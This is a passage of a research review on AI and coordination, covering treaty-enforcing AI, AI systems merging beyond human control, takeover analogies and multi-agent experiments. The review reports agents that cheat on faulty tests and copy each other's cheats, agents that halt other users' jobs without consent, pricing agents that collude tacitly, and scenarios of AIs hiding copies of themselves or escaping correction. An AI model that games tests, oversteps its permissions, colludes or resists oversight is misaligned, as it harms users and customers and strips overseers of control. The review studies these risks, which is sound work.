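Domestic law also constrains a government weakly when that government interprets it. The US constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a 1973 law limits how long a president may keep forces in hostilities without its approval. The executive branch argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as hostilities, and that its strikes on Syria in 2018 did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. Patell and Guest suggest tightening such rules, but some proposed wording would miss the most worrying case, an AI-enabled first strike. One bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and such a strike might meet neither condition.

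Patell and Guest also consider escrow on a national scale, which has three weaknesses. If the United States gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack. Nobody knows how large the deposit should be, because any penalty matters less as the country grows richer. And a state that can overpower its rivals might take the deposit back by force. Their most promising candidate for collateral is computing power. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. The host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, so an aggressor would have to strike its victim and the host at the same time.

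Penalties could also be automatic. A system that detected an American first strike might cut the power to important military data centres. The closest precedent is UN Security Council Resolution 2231 of 2015, which would restore sanctions on Iran after a complaint unless the Council voted to stop them. Both sides would have to trust the detector. The United States would worry that a rival could forge evidence of an attack, and the rival would worry that the Americans could hide a real attack or build new weapons outside the system.

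Patell and Guest are more optimistic when rivals are uncertain, as they would be in practice. In their model, a rival that attacks first suffers a war, and a rival that waits and is then dominated loses more. If war would be a fifth as bad as domination, the rival will wait as long as it puts the chance of domination below 20 per cent. A rival that thinks the United States has only an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage could then tolerate up to a 40 per cent chance that Washington would abuse it. Measures too weak to convince a frightened rival that was certain of a US advantage might convince this one.

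### AI systems that enforce a treaty

Two countries that cannot trust each other might both trust an AI system they built together. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that general AI could preserve a detailed set of goals for an extremely long time, and that the main powers could give an AI-run institution the means to defend those goals. For A and B, such an institution would defend the border equally against an attack by either country. This would solve the commitment problem because A could no longer gain by breaking its promise, even after its army had grown.

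Two parties relying on an AI to enforce a treaty would both need to be sure that training had produced a system that really enforces it, that the system interprets the terms as they do, and that the other side had not planted a hidden loyalty in it. They would also need to know that no more powerful system existed elsewhere. Because the enforcer would need more force than any signatory, an error in its design would be hard to correct. The two parties could correct mistakes if they were able to switch it off together, but each would then have to trust that the other could not do so alone.

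A milder version is to train each country's own AI systems to refuse orders that break a treaty. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how American models should behave. Today's training methods do not make models follow such documents reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. The rule would also have to pass from each generation of AI to the next, so a model would have to refuse to help build a successor without it. Patell and Guest warn that this would mean deliberately suppressing developers' ability to change a system's goals, an ability that many researchers consider essential for safety, and that the same technique could lock in malicious principles as easily as good ones.

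### Binding threats

A device that makes promises believable does the same for threats. A person who threatens to wreck a deal unless she gets most of it may back down when the moment comes, because wrecking it hurts her too. A program that cannot back down will carry out the threat, and the other side knows it. In CT-Bench, where contracts were enforceable, ultimatums worked well for the stronger player. When Red made a take-it-or-leave-it offer while negotiating a points contract on a one-sided board, it came out an average of 7.4 points ahead on the contract.

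The ability to make binding promises gives each side a reason to commit first. Suppose two AI systems are dividing $10 billion. If neither commits in advance, they split it evenly. If one locks in a demand for $7 billion while the other waits, the other accepts the remaining $3 billion because that is better than nothing. If both lock in $7 billion, the deal collapses and both get nothing. Locking in is the better choice for a system only if it thinks its rival is less than 40 per cent likely to do so. If each therefore locks in with a probability of 40 per cent, the deal collapses 16 per cent of the time and each side expects $4.2 billion, compared with $5 billion if neither could bind itself.

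Real systems might do worse, because that calculation assumes that each judges the other's odds correctly. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops that assumption and lets AI systems make partial commitments early, hand decisions to successors and choose when to learn about a rival's commitments. Alice might refuse to look at Bob's messages until it has settled its own position, since Bob gains nothing from a commitment that Alice won't see. But Bob might do the same, and the two could then lock in demands that can't both be met.

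The programs could include a clause that splits the money evenly if both sides have locked in incompatible demands and both programs contain the clause. In the example, each side would demand $7 billion and receive $5 billion. The clause works only if the parties already agree on what a fair split is. That is easy when they have identical claims to a sum of money and much harder for A and B, whose claims reflect unequal armies. Each would have a reason to lock in its own version of fairness first.

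A state that can make binding promises also gives its rivals a reason to force promises from it. Rivals gain little today by forcing the United States to make promises it could later break. If escrowed chips or treaty-enforcing AI made those promises reliable, rivals would have enough to gain to make threatening the United States worthwhile. Patell and Guest leave open how a state could accept reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, without inviting unreasonable ones.

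## AI systems that coordinate with one another

Tools that let people make binding promises could also let AI systems make such promises to each other, with or without their owners' approval. The cryptographer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, gave an early argument that AIs would be unusually good at this. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side hides what it knows. A merger avoids some of these problems but creates agency costs, the costs of keeping managers and staff working for the company instead of themselves.

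Dai expected AIs to find merging much more attractive than companies do. Two AIs could build a third and give it everything they own. The new AI would try to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which score every possible outcome by how much each AI wants it. It would have no private interests to keep in check, and its founders would need to inspect it only once, while building it. Dai thought this inspection would be much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running.

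Suppose one AI wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and each owns 100 tons of steel. A ton makes 1,000 of either product. An invention will soon double the output of one product, but nobody knows which. If the AIs stay separate, each expects to make 150,000 items on average. If they merge with equal weights, their successor will put all 200 tons into whichever product the invention improves and make 400,000 of it, so each founder expects 200,000 of its own product. They could not get this gain by waiting to trade, because the AI whose product didn't improve would keep its steel. The merger works because the losing AI can't back out, a commitment that country A could not make about the die. However, as one reply to Dai pointed out, the successor may completely ignore one founder's goal.

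Dai suggested that a society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton. Minds that cannot merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, but they would need a trusted third party to check the rewriting. The process might stop at two blocs, since no third party would be left.

In 2019 Dai used this argument to reply to Robin Hanson, who had argued that people should care mainly about whether future machines obey the law. Hanson reasoned that if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property, people could live comfortably on their savings, like retirees in a foreign country. Dai answered that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so preserving today's legal institutions would do little to protect people.

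Dai also concludes that corrigible AIs will lose to AIs that accept no human control if merging brings a large advantage. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down, along with any successors it builds. An AI without such an overseer would have little reason to put its assets into a successor that another AI's owner could switch off. The result would be a multipolar trap in which competitors sacrifice human control even though they all value it. Two owners could escape the trap by agreeing that the merged system would answer to both of them. It is therefore most dangerous when some competitors refuse to share control, or when some AIs answer to nobody.

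### Could AI systems merge?

No current AI system can merge in the way Dai describes. His example assumes that each AI has a utility function that someone can extract and average. One critic replied that an AI might behave as if it were maximising something even though its goals were spread through a neural network in a form nobody could write down. Dai answered that the AIs would only need to isolate the parts of the network that encode their goals, and that AIs with easily isolated goals would outcompete the rest. Another sceptic compared AIs reading each other's code to people building trust by exchanging brain scans.

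Defenders of the argument reply that two AIs without utility functions could still train a successor with compromise values. The AIs would not need a formula, but each would have to make sure that the other had not given the successor a hidden loyalty, as two countries would with a treaty-enforcing AI. Dai's single inspection would also be much less useful for a neural network, even if both AIs watched its whole training.

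Software might also be able to break a promise more easily than people can. A program can copy itself to another country and keep running, so it can hide from a government more easily than a person with only one body. When AI systems merge, one founder could hand over its assets but keep a hidden copy of itself and some chips, then wait for a chance to take the assets back. The copy would need computers to run on, so the other founder would have to search for small, secret data centres, which is the same problem that makes an AI treaty hard to verify.

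Some sceptics accept that AIs will eventually coordinate better than people but expect this ability to grow gradually. On this view, cooperating AIs would gain power slowly enough for people to notice and pull back. The argument is more convincing about noticing the danger than about stopping it, because pulling back would mean giving up useful systems while competitors kept theirs, which is another coordination problem.

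### Different ideas of a fair split

AIs that knew how to merge would still have to agree on how much weight to give each one's goals. Stefan Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021) argues that greater intelligence does not guarantee agreement. Suppose two AIs must choose between a plan that gives the first 9 units and the second 3, and a plan that gives each 5. One has learned to prefer the largest total and the other the most equal split. Each refuses offers it considers unfair, because an agent that accepts any offer can be exploited. Both end up with nothing, though either plan would have left both better off.

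Two AIs that bargain by different rules may not reach agreement by reasoning further, because both rules are defensible and each favours a different AI. They would need another rule to choose between the two rules, and they could disagree about that too. They may also start with different beliefs. If one AI thinks its threat is credible and the other thinks it is a bluff, neither gives way. Torges thinks both kinds of mismatch are more likely when companies develop their systems separately, since an AI that trains with similar partners learns conventions that unfamiliar AIs may not share.

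People show something similar in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Torges cites Henrich and colleagues (2005), who found that average offers were usually 42 to 48 per cent among Western students but ranged from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies. There is some evidence that people cooperate less across cultures than within them, but Torges calls it weak because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

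Torges thinks today's developers are better placed to solve the coordination problem than the AIs they will build, because the developers can't foresee who would gain from a given convention and so have less reason to fight over which one to adopt. They could train their systems to be compatible or build one joint system, which amounts to merging the AIs before they exist separately.

This weakens Dai's claim that AIs will merge easily, but people would not necessarily be safer if AIs stayed separate. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments would have considered nuclear war a catastrophe, yet they came close to fighting one. AIs that faithfully served two rival countries could fail in the same way, with far worse weapons.

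### Deals that leave others out

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo supported Dai with several analogies. A tiger that catches one hunter-gatherer must be baffled when the rest of the band attacks it. Hunter-gatherers who destroy a farming village may later face professional soldiers supported for years by thousands of farmers. Europeans fought one another constantly but still divided up much of Africa and Asia. Hanson hopes that the laws of AIs will protect people, but Kokotajlo argued that Native Americans would have been disastrously wrong to expect European laws to protect them as they protected Europeans from one another.

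The Europeans never merged, and Kokotajlo observed that well-coordinated groups have often failed to keep the peace among themselves. Dai's conclusion about law could therefore hold even if AIs cannot merge. AIs would only need to find it easier to make deals with one another than with people, and those deals could be partial and short-lived.

Kokotajlo defended the analogy between people and horses in *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, a discussion of Hanson's views. He expects rival AIs to side with people at first, but thinks these alliances will not last, because people will contribute less as the AIs grow stronger. A sceptic replied that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not begin as servants of particular horses. Kokotajlo agreed that building the AIs gives people a huge advantage, but only if they use it to make AIs that share their aims or to limit what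 AIs can do.

He imagined an island called Atlantis to show that a group that starts out as servants may not stay subordinate. The island hires European workers from 1500 onwards but forbids its own people to learn European ideas. By 1800, Europeans outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy. He thinks it very implausible that the islanders would still be in charge.

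*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* objects that AIs that want different things from people probably want different things from each other too, and that AIs that partly share human aims might form a natural alliance with people. The result would then depend on which side held more force, which returns to Alexander's 51 per cent. In an essay on the conquistadors, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo cautioned that he is not a historian and that such cases prove nothing about AI. They show that a society can lose everything to invaders who are still fighting each other, but not how often this happens.

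### One agent for everyone, or one each

Current agents cannot merge, but experiments can estimate what they would gain from merging by comparing a team of agents with a single agent that serves everyone. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) made this comparison in *Worse Together*, using 77 scenarios in which users competed for something scarce, such as a shared overnight budget of AI usage, code approval before a deadline, or urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. In the team version, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another.

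| Setting and measure | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget, share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code deadline, share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
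| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

Larger teams often stalled. As the number of agents sharing the research budget rose from four to sixteen, the proportion that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents were too forceful. The OpenAI and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value overall, but at the expense of the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk.

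Letting agents message each other did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81 per cent of cases when they could share only the calendar and patient notes, but in 70 per cent when they could also message each other. In the group orders, users' special requests nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent paid before reading them. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed orders, 46 per cent succeeded without any change, and 73 per cent succeeded when the software blocked payment until the agent had read its messages.

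Three plain instructions, such as not to send an urgent patient elsewhere, raised the clinic teams' success to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and 92 per cent for Sonnet 5, higher than the single agent achieved without them. Good procedures may therefore provide much of the benefit of merging agents, at least where someone can set the rules for every agent. But the simulated users were honest about how important their jobs were, and real users would have reason to exaggerate, as they would to an AI mediator.

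Agents that run on the same model can struggle to coordinate when they need to make different choices, because they think alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents with the same information often crowded into one option and left another unused. Giving each agent a different number raised the average number of completed tasks from 6.00 to 7.25 with the Sol model and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. Giving all nine the same number lowered Sol's average to 5.12. Claude Haiku's agents all chose the same option in every version.

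### Nobody's job

Members of a team can also share a goal and still fail to uphold it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. They had to write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the first target, would cost at least $1,445 a patient on average, so the agents had to decide which target to miss.

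Teams of AI agents missed far more sepsis cases than single agents did in order to save money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6 and 5 or less for two weaker models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. For example, when the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

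Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the teams' worse performance to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix it if they did. Across all the models, a single agent outscored a team by 24 points, and the gap fell to 4 once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. For the recommender, the behaviours consistently explained the gap only with Opus 4.7.

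Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to give one programmer authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. In the failures, each agent did its assigned part but none took responsibility for what the user needed from the whole, and there was no plot against the user. All the models in this study were versions of Claude, so teams of other models may behave differently.

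### How cheating spreads

Agents can also learn from each other to break their users' rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated.

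Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted each one. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led some to cheat before they had seen anyone else do it.

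Marking a cheat as rejected only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them cheated too. Agents apparently took the record of a cheat as both permission and a working method, and rejection removed only the permission. Warnings from an honest teammate helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had already accepted.

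To test how far cheating would spread from a single agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30 per cent of agents were cheating, compared with 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents in these networks who went on to a new problem cheated on it, so the cheating did not always carry over to new problems.

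Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied a cheat. Better training might explain this, but Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An owner therefore cannot assume that a model that behaves well alone or in one kind of team will behave well in another team.

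### Sellers that keep prices high

In these experiments, agents readily copied one another but struggled to divide up work. Sellers who want to keep prices high mostly need to copy one another, even though each gains by undercutting the others. Customers benefit when the sellers fail to coordinate.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated markets in which four AI agents each set the price for one firm over 200 periods. Each product cost 1.00 to make. If every firm priced in its own interest, the price would settle at about 1.33, while a monopolist that owned all four would charge 2.05, 54 per cent more. At the monopoly price, each firm earned 0.20 per period. If one firm cut its price to 1.50 while the others held theirs, it would earn 0.34 and each rival would earn 0.08, the same as a firm earns under ordinary competition.

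Lee told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention coordination or undercutting. The agents could not communicate. They saw only a table of recent prices, their own sales and profits, and short notes they had written to themselves. When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Gemini firms captured 72 per cent and DeepSeek firms 24 per cent. GPT firms captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away. Lee used the cheapest version of each model with as little reasoning as possible, so these results are weak evidence of how the strongest models would behave.

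The finding fits earlier research by Fish and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 agents in a two-firm market also settled on high prices without instructions to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) contrasts these agents with older pricing programs, which often needed long training and could be easy for competitors to exploit. Lee also cites evidence from real markets in a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

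Using different AI models in the same market did not reliably restore competition. Mixtures that included Gemini, which tended to open with the highest price, were more collusive than the single-model markets they combined, while mixtures that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one firm using each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Greater differences between the pricing systems may help more. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of the same language model colluded readily, but a language model and a program that learned by trial and error did not. The language model signaled cooperation through its prices, but the other program could not interpret the signals.

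Instructions are a weak defence against collusion between AI agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied how to govern language models that choose how much to sell. According to Lee's review of this research, outside enforcement reduced collusion, but telling the agents not to collude did not. Enforcement is difficult in real markets because competition law generally requires proof of an agreement, and agents that only watch each other's prices never make an agreement.

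Unlike the agents that cheated on Vaid's tests, these pricing agents did what their owners asked, and the harm fell on customers. In markets with a mix of models, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. A regulator that fined only the firm that led prices upwards would miss the firms that profited most.

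## Who gains the ability to coordinate

Better coordination can leave most people worse off if those who gain it use it against the rest. The simulated sellers, for example, coordinated to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Forethought wants people to build AI tools for bargaining, arbitration and inspection, but acknowledges that the same tools could serve price-fixing, crime rings and coups. It also worries that AI companies might use them to collude against everyone else. It thinks automated deals could make people more selfish, because people would rely less on the social ties that now support cooperation, and those ties also reward decent behaviour.

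### What holds back a cartel

Small groups already coordinate more easily than large ones. Suppose five manufacturers overcharge a million customers by $10 a year each, which earns each manufacturer an extra $2 million a year. The manufacturers can agree to do this in ten conversations, one for each pair, while no customer would give up an afternoon to save $10. Forethought notes that small cliques with clear interests often find it easier to see what they share, and that tyrants have limited their subjects' networking for this reason.

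Making coordination easier and less expensive should help the customers most, because effort and expense held them back. The manufacturers are held back by the fear that one of them will confess, because price-fixing is illegal and competition authorities often spare the first firm that does. Confidential tools would remove much of that fear. An AI auditor of the kind that would suit an arms treaty would work equally well for a cartel, inspecting all five firms' sales, reporting only which had undercut the agreed price, and then deleting the records.

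Forethought's sketch of "background networking" has the same problem. AI helpers would infer each person's wishes from their messages and searches, and would introduce two people only when their wishes matched. Dissenters in the dictatorship that Alexander imagined, where everyone hated the rules but feared to say so, could use the system to find one another safely. Army officers who wanted to overthrow an elected government could use it too. Companies and states can use the profiles for surveillance if outsiders can read them, and criminals can use them to collude if nobody can. Forethought suggests a filter to control who sees which data, but it has not settled on an answer.

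Forethought still thinks speeding up some of these coordination tools would do more good than harm. It expects that without better coordination, competition will push AI developers to race ahead as fast as they can, so tools that let them agree on caution may be close to necessary. The rest of society could use the tools to organise against cartels and plotters. Forethought also thinks the tools are so useful that somebody will almost certainly build them anyway, probably for fewer users and with less thought for the dangers.

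That last argument supports making the tools better more than making them sooner, because building them sooner also gives the cartel its version sooner. Forethought partly accepts this. It calls general acceleration "somewhat fraught" and favours tools that are hard to misuse. One such tool would interview up to 300 people about a shared decision and openly revise its proposal until most of them could accept it. Another, which Forethought calls charter tech, would search constitutions and company charters for loopholes. Someone planning a takeover could use the same search, so Forethought wants wide access, which would give the people who live under the rules a chance to find the loopholes first.

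A confidential auditor is the tool a treaty on AI would need most, but it is also one of the easiest to abuse. One way to allow legitimate audits while preventing abuse would be to publish the existence of every audit and the questions it covers, and keep only the inspected data secret. Governments checking a treaty could accept that condition, but manufacturers fixing prices could not do so without exposing their agreement. Forethought considers it an open question whether the benefits outweigh the harms overall.

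### Strikes that cost nothing

Even a perfectly organised group needs some way to make others listen. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and relies on most of them to comply without force. AI that can do their work would remove that need, even if no AI system sought power.

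Suppose a company makes a profit of $400,000 a day, and its workers want a raise that would cost it $50,000 a day. A strike that halts all work costs the owners eight times as much a day as the raise, so they have good reason to settle. If AI could keep nine-tenths of the profit coming in, the strike would cost them only $40,000 a day, and they would lose less from an endless strike than from granting the raise. This would be true even if AI delegates got every worker to strike on the same morning.

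AI could also make rulers less dependent on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to the oil-rich countries that political scientists call rentier states, which depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. They also point out that police and soldiers can refuse orders, and that even dictators have to avoid antagonising the people they recruit from. Automated forces would remove both restraints.

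Oil money does not always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in the 1960s and has remained one. Citizens may therefore keep rights that were secure before their leverage fell, but people who don't yet have those rights are worse off. Kulveit and colleagues think that the need for educated workers helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies within two generations. An autocracy whose economy ran on AI would have much less need to educate its people.

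People might notice that they are losing influence and stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because each loss makes the next one harder to resist. Companies that replace their workers grow richer and can spend more on lobbying and persuasion, which helps them replace more workers. The paper admits that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, since AI companies still need electricians, chip factories, paying customers and the permission of governments. But people will have the most power to interrupt the process early, when it seems least urgent, and any firm or country that paused alone would fall behind.

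### Protest under facial recognition

Citizens who cannot win by striking can still protest, but a protest usually depends on a few people who go first. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why with a model of a hundred people in a square. One will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on, until all hundred are rioting. Without the second person, the first riots alone. Police who can identify the first few people can therefore prevent the riot by deterring only them.

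Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether facial recognition had reduced unrest in China. They matched 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. Police bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest, so the places that bought the most had the most unrest, and simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading.

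Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather. When unrest breaks out somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain, which the police can't control, affect whether people elsewhere join in. The researchers used a statistical procedure to pick the most useful combinations of 18 weather measurements and predict quarterly unrest in each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city. They then checked whether weather that favoured unrest produced less of it where the police already had more AI.

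Police AI weakened the effect of weather on unrest. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, when the unrest predicted from the weather rose by one standard deviation, actual unrest rose by 0.92 standard deviations. Where police had one standard deviation more AI, the rise was 0.69, about a quarter smaller. Where police had bought more high-resolution cameras as well as more AI, the effect of the weather fell by about half, while cameras alone had no effect. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference either, so the result probably isn't due to well-run cities having both newer technology and calmer streets.

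The estimate for AI without cameras is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the analysis it was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The data also don't show whether people stayed at home or were stopped by the police on the way. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. That leaves fewer officers on patrol who might sympathise with a crowd, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear on a larger scale.

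Repression also helped pay for the technology. Firms that received their first security contract in an area with recent unrest produced about 49 per cent more software within two years, some of it for commercial customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting.

All of this predates today's language models, which could in principle read everyone's messages as well as recognise their faces. Later research that measured camera density in China from 8.2 million street-view images supports the main findings. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were densest, while cameras without it had no reliable citywide effect.

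China is an extreme case. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argues that AI's political effects depend on existing institutions, the strength of civil society and how a state adopts the technology. In India, according to the Human Rights Foundation, police have used vans with 360-degree cameras to compare faces at demonstrations with their databases. Opponents have asked the Delhi High Court and the Supreme Court to declare this unconstitutional and order the data destroyed, whereas Chinese protesters have no comparable court to turn to.

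### Forged voices and false crowds

People who want to act together also have to know how many others agree with them. Alexander's boycott needed more than 100,000 customers to leave. If software can sign pledges for people who don't exist, an organiser with 100,000 signatures cannot tell whether the boycott will work. If she knew that half were false, she could wait for 200,000. But she would rarely know the proportion, and the company could add false pledges itself to make the boycott start too early and fail.

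A forgery can also appear too late to be corrected. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an apparently AI-made recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The law restricted election coverage in the final 48 hours, which made it hard for news organisations to rebut the recording. His party came second, though nobody has shown that the recording decided the result.

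Other cases suggest that AI-written propaganda achieves little by itself. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence campaigns whose accounts it banned, and most of these campaigns gained little genuine engagement. In August 2024, for example, it banned the accounts of an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to write long articles and short social media comments, some of them about the US presidential election. Most of the social media posts OpenAI traced to the operation received few or no likes, shares or comments.

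AI made the material easier to produce but did not get people to read it. These are only the campaigns that OpenAI caught, though, and a more effective one might still be running. The evidence that forgery has damaged people's ability to act together is therefore weaker than the evidence on surveillance.

Forgery may do more lasting harm by making people doubt genuine evidence. An official filmed taking a bribe can say the video is fake, and citizens who cannot agree on whether he took the bribe will struggle to unite against him. A system that proves each pledge comes from a different living person would help organisers count their supporters. But supporters who fear surveillance would have to trust whoever issued the proof not to expose them.

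### Armed groups and proxies

Like cartels, militias and terrorist groups struggle to find compatible partners and to check that a partner is genuine, and each contact risks exposure. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) that AI could ease all three problems. Armed groups already cooperate without a common ideology when each has something the other wants, and AI might spot opportunities that their leaders miss, such as two attacks that would do more damage if they happened at the same time.

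States could benefit too. Iran spent four decades building its network of allied forces across the Middle East through training, weapons and money. Kempkey and colleagues think AI could automate much of the routine communication and logistics that such a network needs, which would let other states build one faster.

They hold this view with low confidence. They know of no case in which AI has let armed groups cooperate in ways they could not before, and they think AI is unlikely to make coordinated attacks more frequent, more successful or more severe in the near future. In the longer term, they call each of these "a realistic possibility", which means slightly less than an even chance on the British intelligence scale they use. They rate only whether the danger will rise at all, not by how much.

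Their doubts seem reasonable, because trust between a patron and a militia rests on years of shared risk, and software that arranges deliveries does not replace that trust. A different danger seems at least as serious. Kempkey and colleagues note that groups with close ties to a local population tend to avoid mass killing because they depend on that population for recruits and supplies. If AI let such groups manage with fewer supporters, they would lose some of that restraint, much as a government would if it needed fewer soldiers.

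### Ten thousand residents and a factory

The best reply to these worries is that large groups have the most to gain. Wealthy people and companies can already hire lawyers and lobbyists, while scattered people seldom organise. Krier describes a coalition of 10,000 residents whose delegates face a factory that wants to increase its emissions. He calls the coalition a digital union that can stand up to concentrated wealth.

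Suppose the extra emissions are worth $1 million to the factory and would do $200 of harm to each resident, or $2 million in all. A resident who spends $300 worth of her time organising opposition ends up worse off even if she succeeds. If AI delegates do the same work for a few dollars each, every resident gains by opposing the factory, and the coalition can ask for $2 million in compensation. The factory will refuse because the emissions are worth only $1 million to it, so they don't happen.

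Krier also thinks coalitions would expose abuses. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access. He might still try to bribe an official, but people could compare the secret deal with the open price. Krier would have delegates vote with equal weight instead of bidding on questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, so that money would not decide the outcome.

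The residents can make the factory negotiate, though, because courts will enforce their right to clean air. If the factory had the right to pollute, the residents would have to raise more than $1 million to stop it, over $100 each, which people in a poor neighbourhood might not have. Delegates can organise people who already hold a right, or help others campaign for one, but they cannot replace the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

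*We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* (Kosters, Law and Vendrov, 2026) describes a June 2026 field test at a month-long temporary village in Northern California, where a few hundred people had the chance to try delegates in daily life. Residents created 239 personal agents and told them 505 things they hoped for, from a co-founder to a new home for an 85-pound dog. The agents identified 9,688 possible connections and presented 572 of them, and in 147 cases the people involved started talking. One resident mentioned wanting a trip to the coast, and her agent passed the idea to other residents' agents until someone else set up a group. Delegates might help scattered people discover in this way that they want the same thing.

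The agents found it harder to represent people than to introduce them. Residents created 82 AI personas to divide $10,000 of community money among 35 proposals, and the personas' judgements decided ten rounds of $1,000 each. The owners did not approve the final allocation. One said her persona had voted much as she would have, while another had to correct a vote. Agents also invented details about their owners and used up some of the village's shared computing credits.

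Kosters and colleagues conclude that faithful agents can still strain a community, and they want people to be able to inspect, correct and withdraw decisions made in their name. They suspect that people whose agents deliberate for them read fewer opposing arguments and change their minds less often. The village attracted an unusual number of people who build technology for a living, and nobody in it was trying to defeat the residents, so a dispute with a factory that has a legal department would be a much harder test.

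### Better agents for some

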